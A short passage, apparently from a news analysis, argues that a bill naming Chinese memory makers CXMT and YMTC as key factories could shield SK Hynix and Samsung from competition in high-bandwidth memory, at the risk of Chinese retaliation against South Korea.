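SK Hynix and Samsung might even gain from the bill. CXMT wants to make high-bandwidth memory, their most valuable product, and both drafts included it in the list of key factories, along with YMTC, another Chinese memory maker. A law that kept new machines and foreign engineers out of CXMT's plants would protect the South Korean companies from their most likely Chinese rival. The South Korean government would still have to weigh that benefit against retaliation from China, which buys more South Korean chips than any other country.
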